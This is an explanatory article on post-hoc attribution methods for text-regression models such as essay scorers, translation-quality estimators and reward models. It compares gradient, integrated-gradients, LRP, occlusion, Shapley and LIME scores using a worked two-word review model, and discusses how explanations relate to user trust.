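# Explaining text-regression models after training, and whether the explanations earn users' trust

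## Text regression and what an explanation of a score claims

Text regression is the task of predicting a number from a text, such as a grade for a school essay, a quality score for a machine-translated sentence or a reward for a chatbot's answer. A text regressor is any model that does this. Its scale can be continuous (anything from 0 to 100) or only ordered (grades 1 to 6).

Post-hoc explanation methods try to explain a model's score after training, without changing the model. The most common ones assign every word in the text a positive or negative number, such as +0.3 points for "therefore" or −0.4 for a misspelling. Researchers built most of these methods for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. In *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) observed that regression had received little attention by comparison, and they discouraged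 practitioners from applying classifier methods to regression unchanged.

### How a text becomes a number

*RELISH* (Su and Lease, 2026) defines text regression as using many pairs of a text x and a target number y* to learn a function ŷ(x) whose outputs have the smallest possible error against the targets.

In the most familiar design, software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up an embedding for each token, a list of numbers that the model learned in training. (The list has 768 entries in the essay scorers of *Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Context* (2025), which use variants of BERT, a widely used language model.) Next comes a transformer encoder, a stack of layers that recomputes each token's vector from the vectors of all the tokens around it. After a few layers "good" in "not good" has a different vector from "good" in "very good".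 A pooling step then reduces all these vectors to one, either by averaging them or by keeping only the vector of a special token that the software puts at the start of every text. Finally a linear output turns the pooled vector h into a score:

ŷ = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a constant.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error averaged over the training texts. *Reducing the Cost* (2024), on scoring short exam answers, trains BERT this way but adds a sigmoid function to keep the output between 0 and 1. The choice of error measure matters because squared error grows with the distance between the guess and the target. If the target is 1.0, a guess of 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01 and a guess of 0.1 has one of 0.81. Su and Lease point out that the usual training loss of a language model treats both guesses as wrong tokens, regardless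 of which is nearer.

In the last step, each entry of h simply adds its weight times its value to the score. The difficulty is relating those entries back to the text, because the encoder has already mixed every word with its neighbours. The pooling method also matters. Su and Lease argue that averaging can dilute a cue found in only a few words, and their model replaces it with a learned summary that goes over the token vectors several times.

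### Essays, translations and rewards

In essay scoring, the model of *Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Context* passes a student's essay through the encoder and a few more network layers, then returns a predicted grade. According to *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models* (2025), however, the typical procedure gives the model one output per possible grade and trains it as a classifier. Such a model is still a text regressor in the broad sense, because the grades have an order, but an explanation of it has to specify which output it concerns. The probability of a 4 can fall because a 3 became more likely, which is bad for the student, or because a 5 did, which is good.

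Quality estimation means predicting how good a translation is without a human reference translation. In *Translation Error Detection as Rationale Extraction* (Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras, 2021), the source sentence and its translation form a single input, with a separator between them. XLM-R, a multilingual encoder, processes the pair, and a small network maps the start token's vector to a quality score. Human raters supplied the training scores on a scale from 0 to 100. Whether a word in the translation is an error depends on the source sentence and the rest of the translation.

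A reward model scores a language model's responses, usually so that developers can train the language model towards higher scores. The reward models in *CRISP* (2026) start from an existing language model and add a linear output that computes the score r from the last token's vector h, as r = w·h + b. In this type of language model, a token's vector doesn't depend on later tokens, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the structure as identical to BERT's, except that it uses the last token instead of the special token at the start.

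Unlike models trained with squared error, reward models typically learn from pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. The standard Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that response A beats response B as σ(r_A − r_B), where σ is the sigmoid and r_A and r_B are the rewards. Rewards of 1 and 0 give A a 73% chance, and so do rewards of 101 and 100. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, adding the same constant to every reward does not change these probabilities. A reward of 2.3 can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with other rewards.

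### Asking a language model for a grade

There is a quite different way to get a number out of a text, which is to prompt a general-purpose language model with something like "Grade this answer from 1 to 5". No layer of the model outputs a score. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the digits among them, and the simplest procedure is to take the likeliest digit. The alternative is the expected score, the sum of each grade times its probability. In the notation of *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026), that is

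s = Σ p(y)·y

Suppose the model gives grade 4 a probability of 0.6, grade 3 a probability of 0.3 and grade 2 a probability of 0.1. The most likely grade is 4, and the expected score is 2.4 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 3.5.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared using a model's likeliest grade with averaging over its distribution of grades. They tested both on collections of response pairs in which people had marked the better response. Averaging agreed with the people more often in 92 of 120 comparisons. One reason is that the likeliest grade is coarse. On a nine-point scale, a small Llama model's likeliest grade was the same for both responses in 35% of the pairs in one collection.

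The coarseness of the most likely grade is also a problem for explanation. Deleting a word may lower the expected score from 3.5 to 3.4 but leave the most likely grade at 4, so the word appears to have no effect when judged by the grade. Wang and colleagues found that having the model write out its reasoning before the grade narrows the distribution and pulls the expected score towards the most likely grade, so the expected score then has some of the same problem.

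### Which models give access to gradients

The gradient of a score gives the rate at which the score changes for a small change in each input number. Computing it requires the model's weights and uses the same backward pass through the network as training. Anyone who has the weights of an essay scorer, a quality estimation model or a reward model can therefore compute its gradients.

The same is true of a prompted language model with open weights, as long as one explains its expected score. *REAL* (2026), a paper on training language models as judges, even uses ordinary backpropagation to improve the numerical prediction. The most likely grade doesn't work for this purpose because it jumps from one whole number to the next, and its gradient is zero between jumps.

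With a commercial model behind an API, the customer sends text and gets text back. This rules out gradient-based attribution, as Picov and Goru (2026) point out in *RoPE-LIME*, and leaves methods that alter the input and record how the output changes. Their workaround computes the attribution on a smaller open model instead, so the result may describe that model rather than the closed one.

Even the expected score cannot always be calculated, because it requires the probability of each grade. OpenAI, on its API page *Create chat completion*, lists token log probabilities as an optional output but warns that support for such options can differ for newer reasoning models. Microsoft listed log probabilities as unsupported in its 2025 documentation for reasoning models on its own service. A user without these probabilities can still request the grade many times and average the answers, but this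 costs more and gives a somewhat noisy estimate.

### Local attribution

The explanations discussed here are local, meaning that each one explains a single prediction. A global explanation would describe the model's strategy over all inputs. Attribution means dividing the prediction among the parts of the input, and the share assigned to a word or token is its attribution score. Post-hoc explanations are produced after a model is trained, in contrast to designing the model to be simple enough to explain.

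Letzgus and colleagues use a linear model to separate two quantities that are easy to confuse. Take a crude (and invented) essay scorer that gives 1 point plus 0.01 points per word. Its sensitivity to length is 0.01 points per word, and that is the same for every essay. The contribution of length is something else, because it depends on the essay and on what one compares it with. Against a 300-word essay, a 400-word essay gains 0.01 × (400 − 300) = 1 point from its length, and a 200-word essay loses 1 point. In general, feature i of a linear model contributes

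R_i = w_i × (x_i − x̃_i)

where w_i is the sensitivity, x_i the value in the text at hand and x̃_i the value in the reference input, the neutral or comparison text. An attribution score of this kind also has a unit. It comes in points, stars or whatever else the model predicts, and a reader can check it against the size of the score.

For a classifier, the comparison is often obvious, because the explanation can show what put the input on one side of the boundary between classes. A grade of 4 out of 6 has no such boundary. One can ask why it isn't 0, why it isn't 6, or why it is half a point below the class average. Each question contrasts the prediction with a different output, called the reference value. Letzgus and colleagues warn that many methods assume a reference value of zero without stating it. An explanation of an essay grade may then mostly describe what separates an ordinary essay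 from a blank page, which is probably not what the student wanted to know. Zero is even harder to interpret as a reference value for a reward model, because it has no fixed meaning there.

When a method assigns −0.4 to a misspelled word, it claims that the word lowers this model's score for this essay by 0.4 points relative to its score for the chosen reference. Whether misspellings should lower the score is a separate question. Correcting the word may not raise the score by exactly 0.4 points, because in a nonlinear model the effect of one word can depend on the others.

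### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. Plausibility is how well it agrees with the reasons a person would give. According to Fomicheva and colleagues, plausible explanations are meant to persuade users, while faithful ones help developers understand what their model is doing.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives a well-known example of an explanation that is implausible but apparently faithful to the model. A classifier sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of messages held back from training. The explanation of one prediction gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are scraps of message headers that nobody would offer as reasons. Yet "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the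 atheism group, so the explanation had very likely picked up a pattern the classifier had learned. The same can happen when a model predicts a score. An essay scorer, for example, could learn to reward a header that one school prints on its essays.

The opposite case, where an explanation seems reasonable but is false, is more of a problem. If an essay scorer's output depends only on length, an explanation that highlights grammatical mistakes is false, but a teacher would find it entirely reasonable. She can't detect the error by looking at the highlighted words because she can only compare them with her own view of the essay.

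### Understanding, stated trust and reliance

Much of the interest in explanations comes from the hope that they will make people trust models. "Trust" here covers three things, and one can change without the others. Understanding is knowing how the model behaves, for instance being able to predict its output on a new text. Stated trust is what people report in questionnaires or interviews. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series* (2021), which studied measurements over time rather than text, asked participants whether the explanations were good enough for them to trust the predictions; for one of its two methods, 31.6% felt that they were. Reliance is the extent to which people's decisions follow the model's output.

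The literature has not always distinguished between trust, the decision to act on a prediction, and understanding. Ribeiro and colleagues define trusting a prediction as trusting it enough to take some action based on it, which ties an attitude to a decision. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) describes earlier studies that took trust to mean trust in the model's correctness and tested whether users could guess the right label from an explanation, which is closer to a test of understanding.

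Someone who learns that the newsgroup classifier depends on the word "Posting" understands it better but has good reason to trust it less. Stated trust can also differ from reliance. Suppose two teachers use the same essay scorer. One rates its trustworthiness six out of seven but regrades every essay herself because the school requires it. The other can predict its behavior well and rates it two out of seven, but he has 120 essays due on Monday and enters its grades unchanged. Judging by their ratings alone, we would wrongly expect the first teacher's students to be the ones who get the machine's grades.

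The goal is appropriate reliance, which means that users follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. More reliance isn't automatically better, because an explanation that persuades people to accept every score raises reliance on bad scores as well as good ones.

### A model with two words

A model small enough to work out by hand makes it easier to see what attribution methods do. Suppose a text regressor gives product reviews a star rating and responds to only two words:

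f = 3 + 1.5g − 2.5gn

The variable g is 1 if the review contains "good" and 0 if it doesn't, and n does the same for "not". The two words can occur in four combinations, two of which get the same rating:

| Words in the review | g | n | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| "good" | 1 | 0 | 4.5 |
| "not" | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| "not" and "good" | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The word "not" has no effect by itself because it appears in the formula only multiplied by g. Next to "good", it lowers the score by 2.5 stars. This whole model fits on one line, but a real encoder contains far too many such interactions for anyone to write down.

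The model predicts a rating of 3 for a review that contains neither "not" nor "good", and 2 for a review that contains both. Most English speakers would blame "not" for the lost star. But "not" alone does not change the rating, and the model subtracts 2.5 stars only when both words are present. The formula describes this model completely, but it does not determine how to divide the shared term between the two words.

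## How gradient-based methods assign a score to each word

Gradient-based methods use a score's gradient to divide the score among the words. In the two-word review model, f = 3 + 1.5g − 2.5gn, the gradient for "good" is 1.5 − 2.5n and the gradient for "not" is −2.5g. In a review with both words, g and n are both 1, so the gradient is −1.0 for "good" and −2.5 for "not".

A real text regressor takes as input a list of token numbers from a vocabulary. No token lies between 2,204 and 2,205, so the input has no variable for "good" that one could increase slightly. Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, point out that looking up a token's embedding is typically not differentiable, so gradient methods have to start from the embedding. A single backward pass then gives the derivative of the score with respect to every entry of every embedding.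 For a 500-token essay with 768-entry embeddings, that makes 384,000 derivatives.

### One number per token

The next step is to reduce each token's 768 derivatives to a single number. Write e for the token's embedding and ∇ for the list of derivatives. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, set out two ways to do it:

norm: ‖∇‖ = √(∇₁² + ∇₂² + … )

dot product: ∇ · e = ∇₁e₁ + ∇₂e₂ + …

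The norm of the gradient is the rate at which the score changes when the embedding moves in the direction of steepest change. It is never negative, so it can't show whether a word raised or lowered a grade. The dot product of the gradient and the embedding, usually called gradient times input, estimates how much of the score would disappear if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the gradient stayed the same along the way. It can be positive or negative, and it has the same unit as the score.

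The gradient norm and gradient times input can give very different scores. Suppose embeddings had only two entries and a token's gradient were (0.3, 0.4), which has a norm of 0.5. If the token's embedding is (1, 2), gradient times input is 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1. If it is (4, −3), the result is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. The model is equally sensitive in both cases, but gradient times input estimates that the token contributed nothing in the second.

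Bastings and Filippova call the gradient "sensitivity" and the contribution "saliency". Miglani and colleagues use "saliency" for the plain gradient, so a reader can't tell from the name alone which quantity a heatmap shows. Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020) use a third variant in *QUACKIE*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers. They add up the derivatives without multiplying them by anything. That sum is the rate at which the score changes when all 768 entries rise by the same amount, and it is hard to say what such a change would mean for a word.

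### Putting split words back together

Miglani and colleagues give the example of "spending", which a tokenizer can cut into "sp" and "ending". If the pieces have signed scores in the model's own unit, it is natural to merge them by adding. If "sp" has +0.3 and "ending" has −0.1, "spending" gets +0.2, and the total over the text stays the same. Adding further gives scores for phrases, sentences or paragraphs. Taking the larger score instead would give +0.3 and lose the −0.1. Norms don't add up to the model's score, and adding them favors words that the tokenizer cuts into many pieces.

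Merging the scores for parts of a word also removes some unimportant disagreements between methods. In a film review from *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023), one method highlights the "gr" in "greasiest" and another highlights the "ea".

The rule for combining token scores can matter a good deal. Rychener and colleagues merged token scores into sentence scores, by sum or by maximum, and checked how often the top sentence contained the answer to a question. For one of their two classifiers, plain gradients ranked the answer sentence first 91% of the time with sums and 81% with maximums. For integrated gradients, the figures were 86% with sums and 87% with maximums.

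### Where gradient times input fails

In "not good", both inputs equal 1, so gradient times input equals the gradient, which is −1.0 for "good" and −2.5 for "not". These scores sum to −3.5, but the model predicts 2 stars for the review and 3 for the empty text, a difference of only −1.0 to divide between the words. The gradient measures the effect of small changes when both words are present, and each word has a different effect when the other is missing.

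Saturation causes a second kind of error. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates it with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient times input is also zero, even though x is responsible for the entire output. An essay scorer could behave like this if it awarded at most one point for linking words and reached that maximum after three. In an essay with ten linking words, each would get an attribution score of about zero.

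### Integrated gradients

The method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, integrated gradients, collects gradients along the whole way from the reference input to the text. Let x be the list of all input numbers for the text and x′ the same list for the reference input. The points on the straight line between them are

x(α) = x′ + α(x − x′), with α running from 0 to 1,

and input number i gets the score

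IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x(α)) dα.

The integral is the average gradient along the line. To score a word in a real model, one computes this for each of the 768 entries of its embedding and adds the results.

In the review model, take the empty text as the reference input. Along the line, g and n both equal α, so the gradient for "good" is 1.5 − 2.5α and the gradient for "not" is −2.5α:

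| α | Gradient for "good" | Gradient for "not" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| 0.4 | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 0.8 | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| 1 | −1.0 | −2.5 |

The averages are 1.5 − 1.25 = +0.25 for "good" and −1.25 for "not". They sum to −1.0, the difference between 2 stars and 3.

"Good" had a gradient of −1.0, but its integrated-gradients score is +0.25. Near the start of the line there is hardly any "not" in the text, so more "good" raises the rating. Past α = 0.6 there is enough "not" for more "good" to lower it. The plain gradient is taken only at the last row of the table, whereas integrated gradients averages over the whole line, where the early gains slightly outweigh the later losses. Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. When "not" is already in place, adding "good" does lower the rating by one star.

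### Why the scores add up

The property that the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′) is completeness, and it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Define φ(α) = f(x(α)), the model's output at each point on the line. At the ends, φ(0) = f(x′) and φ(1) = f(x). By the chain rule, the slope of φ is

φ′(α) = Σ_i ∂f/∂x_i (x(α)) × (x_i − x′_i).

The fundamental theorem says that the integral of a slope equals the difference between the end values:

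f(x) − f(x′) = ∫₀¹ φ′(α) dα = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x(α)) dα = Σ_i IG_i.

The proof requires the function to be continuous, with derivatives missing only at isolated kinks, as is true of ordinary neural networks. The output need not be a probability. Sundararajan and colleagues remark that completeness is most clearly desirable when people use the score as a number, such as an insurance premium estimated by a model.

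The proof would also work for a curved path. If a path first adds "good" and then "not", "good" gets +1.5 and "not" gets −2.5. In the opposite order, "not" gets 0 and "good" gets −1.0. Both pairs sum to −1.0, so completeness doesn't determine which is right. The straight line adds both words at the same rate, so it splits the −2.5 from their interaction equally between them. Letzgus and colleagues warn that integrated gradients typically covers only the segment between the reference input and the text, so the explanation may miss parts of the model's behavior elsewhere.

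### Computing the integral

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m points:

IG_i ≈ (x_i − x′_i) × (1/m) × Σ_k ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), with k running from 1 to m.

With ten steps, the scores for the review model are +0.125 for "good" and −1.375 for "not", which sum to −1.25 instead of −1.0. With 50 steps, they sum to −1.05. Completeness therefore provides an error check. If the sum of the scores is too far from f(x) − f(x′), the calculation needs more steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the gap within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was highly nonlinear.

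For a text regressor, a fixed tolerance such as 0.05 points can make more sense than a percentage of the difference between the essay's score and the reference input's score. If the essay scores 3.52 and the reference input scores 3.50, 5% of the difference is only 0.001 points.

A small gap shows only that the integral was computed accurately. Enguehard raised the number of steps from 50 to 250 for a BERT sentiment classifier, which cut the average gap from 0.304 to 0.055. But the explanations hardly improved on a test that removes the highest-ranked words and measures how far the predicted probability falls (0.345 before, 0.352 after).

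### Points that are not words

Half of a "not" is easy to imagine in the review model. In a real model, the halfway point is a list of 768 numbers between the embedding of "not" and that of the reference token, and usually no word has that embedding. Because the network learned only from real words, its gradients at such points may reflect behavior that no actual text would produce, and the average gives these gradients the same weight as the others.

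*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) replaces the straight line with a path that stays closer to the embeddings of real words. Starting from the word, the algorithm picks a nearby word as an anchor, adjusts the anchor's embedding so that every entry moves only towards the reference, and repeats the search from the anchor. For a sentiment classifier built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, this reduced the average distance between the points on the path and the nearest real word from 0.344 to 0.227, so most of the points are presumably still not words.

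Completeness still holds, but adding steps lengthens this path rather than dividing it more finely, and the numerical error grows. Sanyal and Ren instead insert midpoints between neighboring points. Three rounds of this reduced the error from 4.9% to 1.9%.

Discretized integrated gradients did better than the existing gradient methods in eight of nine combinations of sentiment classifier and review collection. Those tests used the padding token as the reference, and the choice of reference turned out to matter more than the path. When Enguehard repeated the comparison with the mask token, ordinary integrated gradients beat the discretized version in all nine combinations on the word-removal test. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) proposed another path close to real words and reported gains on nearly all its measures for sentiment classification and question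 answering.

### Zero, padding and mask tokens

"The empty text" is easy to define for the review model, but an encoder requires an embedding in every position. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the all-zero embedding. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is the extreme case of an unimportant word. They concede that it isn't a valid input to a text model.

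The padding token is the filler that software adds to make short texts as long as the others in a batch. Enguehard objects that its embedding is untrained and could lie close to that of a meaningful word. The mask token, by contrast, has stood in for all kinds of words during training, because models like BERT learn by guessing the words it hides. Generative models such as GPT-2 have no mask token, so Enguehard uses padding for them instead. The same limitation probably applies to many reward models, since developers build them from generative models.

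The choice of reference token makes a large difference to integrated gradients. For the DistilBERT classifier on short film reviews, removing the fifth of words that integrated gradients ranked highest lowered the predicted probability by an average of 0.251 with the padding reference and 0.445 with the mask. Gradient times input, which doesn't use a chosen reference token, scored 0.112 both times, so the test was about equally hard.

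Many encoders compute the score from a special start token. If the reference input replaces this token along with the words, completeness gives it a share of the score difference too. Suppose an essay scores 2 points more than the reference input and the start token gets 1.5 of them. The words then share only 0.5 points, so if the software hides special tokens, the visible scores don't add up to the 2-point difference. The simplest solution is to keep special tokens such as this one unchanged in the reference input. Their x_i − x′_i is then zero, and so is their score. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for their translation system by setting the embeddings of all tokens except the start and end markers to zero.

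### Moving one word at a time

Even when a path uses only real words, the texts along it can be nonsense, because all the words change at once. Enguehard's sequential integrated gradients handles each word separately, moving only that word from the mask token to its real embedding while the rest of the text stays unchanged. On the word-removal test, it beat ordinary integrated gradients in seven of the nine combinations.

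But completeness now holds only for each word separately. The 768 scores of word i sum to f(x) minus the model's output for the text with word i masked. In "not good" this gives −1.0 and −2.5 again, because the method counts the shared term in both words' scores. For the BERT classifier, the average gap between the sum of all scores and the difference to be explained was 4.82, compared with 0.304 for ordinary integrated gradients.

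The equation also makes the integral seem unnecessary, because running the model once with the word and once with the mask token, then subtracting, gives the same total for that word. At the level of whole words, sequential integrated gradients is therefore equivalent to masking one word at a time, apart from a final rescaling that removes the unit. This may explain why it does well on a test that removes words. The gradient version is also far slower than masking. It took about five days to explain 2,000 long film reviews for the BERT classifier on a single graphics card.

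### SmoothGrad

Gradients can change erratically between nearly identical inputs. SmoothGrad makes several copies of the input, adds a little random noise to each, and averages their gradients. Letzgus and colleagues note that the extra runs take additional computing time. Another problem with text is that, again, an embedding with added noise doesn't correspond to any word.

SmoothGrad doesn't help with "not good". The gradient for "good" is 1.5 − 2.5n, and if the noise on n averages zero, the gradient still averages −1.0. In Rychener and colleagues' benchmark, SmoothGrad with five noisy copies found the right sentence 91% of the time for one classifier, the same as the plain gradient. For the other classifier, its rate was 61%, compared with 75% for the plain gradient. They suspect that summing scores over embedding entries and whole sentences already averages out the noise. Five copies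 are also very few to average over.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the score itself and passes it backwards through the network. At each layer, every neuron divides the relevance it has received among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

R_j = Σ_k (z_jk / Σ_j z_jk) × R_k

Here z_jk is the contribution of neuron j to neuron k in the layer above, and R is relevance. If a neuron has a relevance of 2 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 1.5 and 0.5. When contributions nearly cancel, the division becomes unstable. With contributions of 3 and −2.9, for example, the inputs would receive 60 and −58. Practical versions therefore add a small number to the denominator or give extra weight to positive connections. Letzgus and colleagues note that without the extra weight, LRP gives the same scores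 as gradient times input in networks of simple ReLU neurons.

The total stays the same from layer to layer as long as none of it is assigned to the network's constants (biases). But this form of LRP distributes the whole score, which amounts to using a reference value of zero.

*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which uses LRP to study forecasting models, writes the method as the input times a modified gradient. Special rules change the backward pass at certain layers. The backward pass can start from any single number, such as a regression model's prediction, so the method also works for text regressors. Writing the rules for each new architecture used to be laborious. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) instead attaches them to the individual operations that deep-learning software records during the forward pass.

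### What transformers do to relevance

In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) trace the unreliability of gradients in transformers mainly to layer normalization and attention. Layer normalization rescales a vector to a standard size, so doubling all the vector's entries does not change the layer's output. Gradient times input measures the effect of scaling all the entries together, so it is practically zero for a vector that affects the score only through such a layer, however important the vector is. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can avoid this by treating the scaling factor as a constant.

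Attention multiplies a weight, which determines how much one token draws on another, by a value, which is the information it draws. Both depend on the words, so attention poses the same problem as the product gn. Ali and colleagues treat the weights as constants and pass all the relevance through the values. If "not" affected the review model's output only through such a weight, it would score 0 and "good" would score −1.0.

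According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions of LRP for transformers also skipped the feed-forward blocks and applied LRP's rules only inside the attention blocks. The method that Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues describe in *AttnLRP* (2024) covers the whole network and takes roughly as much computation as one backward pass. They report that it explains LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5 more faithfully than earlier methods did. These are language models, not text regressors, but reward models often have the same layers with a different output on top.

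Later work has found problems with these rules too. *Revisiting LRP* points out that existing versions ignore positional encoding, which records each token's place in the text, so the relevance scores no longer add up to the model's output. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) proves that AttnLRP's rules for products can give different explanations for two networks that compute the same function.

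The review model shows how this can happen. Suppose a rule divides the relevance of a product equally between its factors. For "not good", the form f = 3 + 1.5g − 2.5gn gives "good" 1.5 from the first term and −1.25 from the product, a total of +0.25. The same function can be written as f = 3 + g × (1.5 − 2.5n). The product is then −1.0, and "good" gets half of it, −0.5. The ratings are identical for every review, but the score for "good" has changed sign. Integrated gradients gives +0.25 either way, because it depends only on the function.

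## How perturbation methods explain a model from its inputs and outputs

Perturbation methods change the text, run the model again and compare the scores. They need no gradients, so they work for any model that takes a text and returns a number. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) fits 26 such methods into one framework. The methods differ in how they remove part of the input, which output they explain, and how they turn the results into one number per word. In the two-word review model, removing a word means setting g or n to 0, so the remaining choice is how to summarize the results.

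### Occlusion

The simplest method, occlusion, removes one word at a time. Word i gets the score

φ_i = f(x) − f(x without word i)

The method runs the model N + 1 times on a text of N words, once on the full text and once for each word, with that word removed. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) credits it to Zeiler and Fergus (2014). Miglani and colleagues call it feature ablation.

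In "not good", occlusion gives −1.0 to "good" and −2.5 to "not", the same scores as gradient times input. They sum to −3.5 instead of −1.0 because each score includes the full interaction between the two words.

Words that can stand in for each other cause the opposite error. Suppose an essay scorer adds 1 point if an essay has at least one linking word, and a student uses two, "therefore" and "however". Deleting either one leaves the score unchanged, so both get 0, although together they add 1 point. Each 0 is correct as a prediction of what happens if the student deletes only that word, but it isn't the word's share of the grade.

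### Shapley values

Occlusion removes a word only from the complete text, whereas Shapley values average the word's effect over all combinations of the other words. Shapley values come from game theory, where they are used to divide a joint gain among cooperating players.

To compute them, start with the empty text and put the words back into their places one at a time, recording how much the score changes with each. Then do the same for every other order of insertion and average the changes:

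| Order of insertion | Change from adding "good" | Change from adding "not" |
|---|---|---|
| "good", then "not" | +1.5 | −2.5 |
| "not", then "good" | −1.0 | 0 |
| Average | +0.25 | −1.25 |

Each row sums to −1.0, so the averages do too. In general,

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! × (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of words other than word i (a coalition, in game theory), and f(S) is the score when only the words in S are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the words in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

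Letzgus and colleagues list four axioms that only the Shapley value satisfies:

- Efficiency is another name for completeness.
- Symmetry gives equal scores to two words that have the same effect in every combination.
- The null-player axiom gives 0 to a word that never changes the score.
- Linearity means that if a model is the sum of two models, each word's score is the sum of its scores in the two.

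The review model shows why these axioms allow only one attribution. By linearity, we can treat 3, 1.5g and −2.5gn as separate models. The constant 3 gives nothing to either word. In 1.5g, "not" is a null player and gets 0, so efficiency assigns the whole 1.5 to "good". In −2.5gn, the two words have identical effects, so each gets −1.25. The totals are +0.25 for "good" and −1.25 for "not". Any function of present and absent words can be written as a sum of such products, so the same argument works for every model, and each product is always split equally among its words.

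Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derive the same formula from a different list of properties and call their version SHAP. One of these properties, consistency, requires that a word's score not fall if the model changes so that the word's effect grows or stays the same in every combination. Occlusion also satisfies consistency but violates completeness.

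These scores also suit reward models, because adding a constant to every reward changes none of them.

### Why integrated gradients gives the same numbers here

Integrated gradients also gave +0.25 and −1.25. Along its straight-line path, g and n both equal α, so the gradient of gn with respect to either word is α, which averages 1/2. For a product of k different words, the gradient is α^(k−1), which averages 1/k. So integrated gradients also splits each product equally among its words, and it matches the Shapley values for any model that is a sum of such products.

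Now change the formula slightly:

f = 3 + 1.5g − 2.5g²n

Because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, all four reviews keep their ratings, and the Shapley values stay the same. But the gradient for "good" is now 1.5 − 5α² along the line, which averages −0.17, and the gradient for "not" averages −0.83. The two averages still sum to −1.0, but the score for "good" has changed sign.

Shapley values depend only on the model's outputs for texts formed by removing words, whereas integrated gradients depends on how the model behaves at points between those texts. Training does not make a real encoder behave like a simple product at those points, so the two methods will usually disagree.

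### LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME in the same paper as their newsgroup example. LIME fits a linear model to the complicated model's behavior around one text and presents the linear model's coefficients as the explanation. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes the steps of the standard software.

Suppose a review has d different words. LIME picks a number s from 1 to d, all equally likely, and deletes s randomly chosen words wherever they occur. It repeats this 5,000 times by default and runs the model on every shortened text. For each one, a list z of ones and zeros records which words are left, and a weight π measures how close the shortened text is to the original:

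π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / 2ν²)

The bandwidth ν determines how fast the weight falls, and its default is 0.25. A text that has lost a quarter of its words has a weight of 0.87. At half the words the weight is 0.50, and at nine tenths it is 0.02. LIME then chooses the intercept β₀ and the coefficients β that minimize

Σ π × (y − β₀ − β · z)² + λ‖β‖²

where the sum covers the shortened texts and y is the model's score for each. The last term keeps the coefficients small, but Mardaoui and Garreau show that it hardly matters with 5,000 samples and a few dozen words.

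Applied to the review model, a simplified version uses all four texts with equal weights. The coefficient of "good" is then the average rating with the word minus the average without it, (4.5 + 2)/2 − (3 + 3)/2 = +0.25. For "not" it is (3 + 2)/2 − (3 + 4.5)/2 = −1.25. These are the Shapley values again. The intercept is 3.625, so the fitted model predicts 3.625 + 0.25 − 1.25 = 2.625 stars for "not good", while the real model gives 2.0. Its predictions for the other three texts are also off by 0.625, because no linear formula can express that "not" matters only next to "good".

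The match with the Shapley values doesn't hold for larger models. If a model gave 1 point only when three particular words all occurred, the equal-weight fit would give each word 0.25, for a total of 0.75, while their Shapley values would be 1/3 each.

Equal weights correspond to a very large bandwidth. With a very small bandwidth, only the full text and the texts missing one word affect the fit, which then reproduces the occlusion scores of −1.0 and −2.5. So the coefficient of "good" goes from positive to negative as the bandwidth shrinks, although the model stays the same. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments, the coefficient of "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth. According to the documentation of ELI5, a package with its own version of LIME, changing the neighborhood size can also produce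 the opposite explanation.

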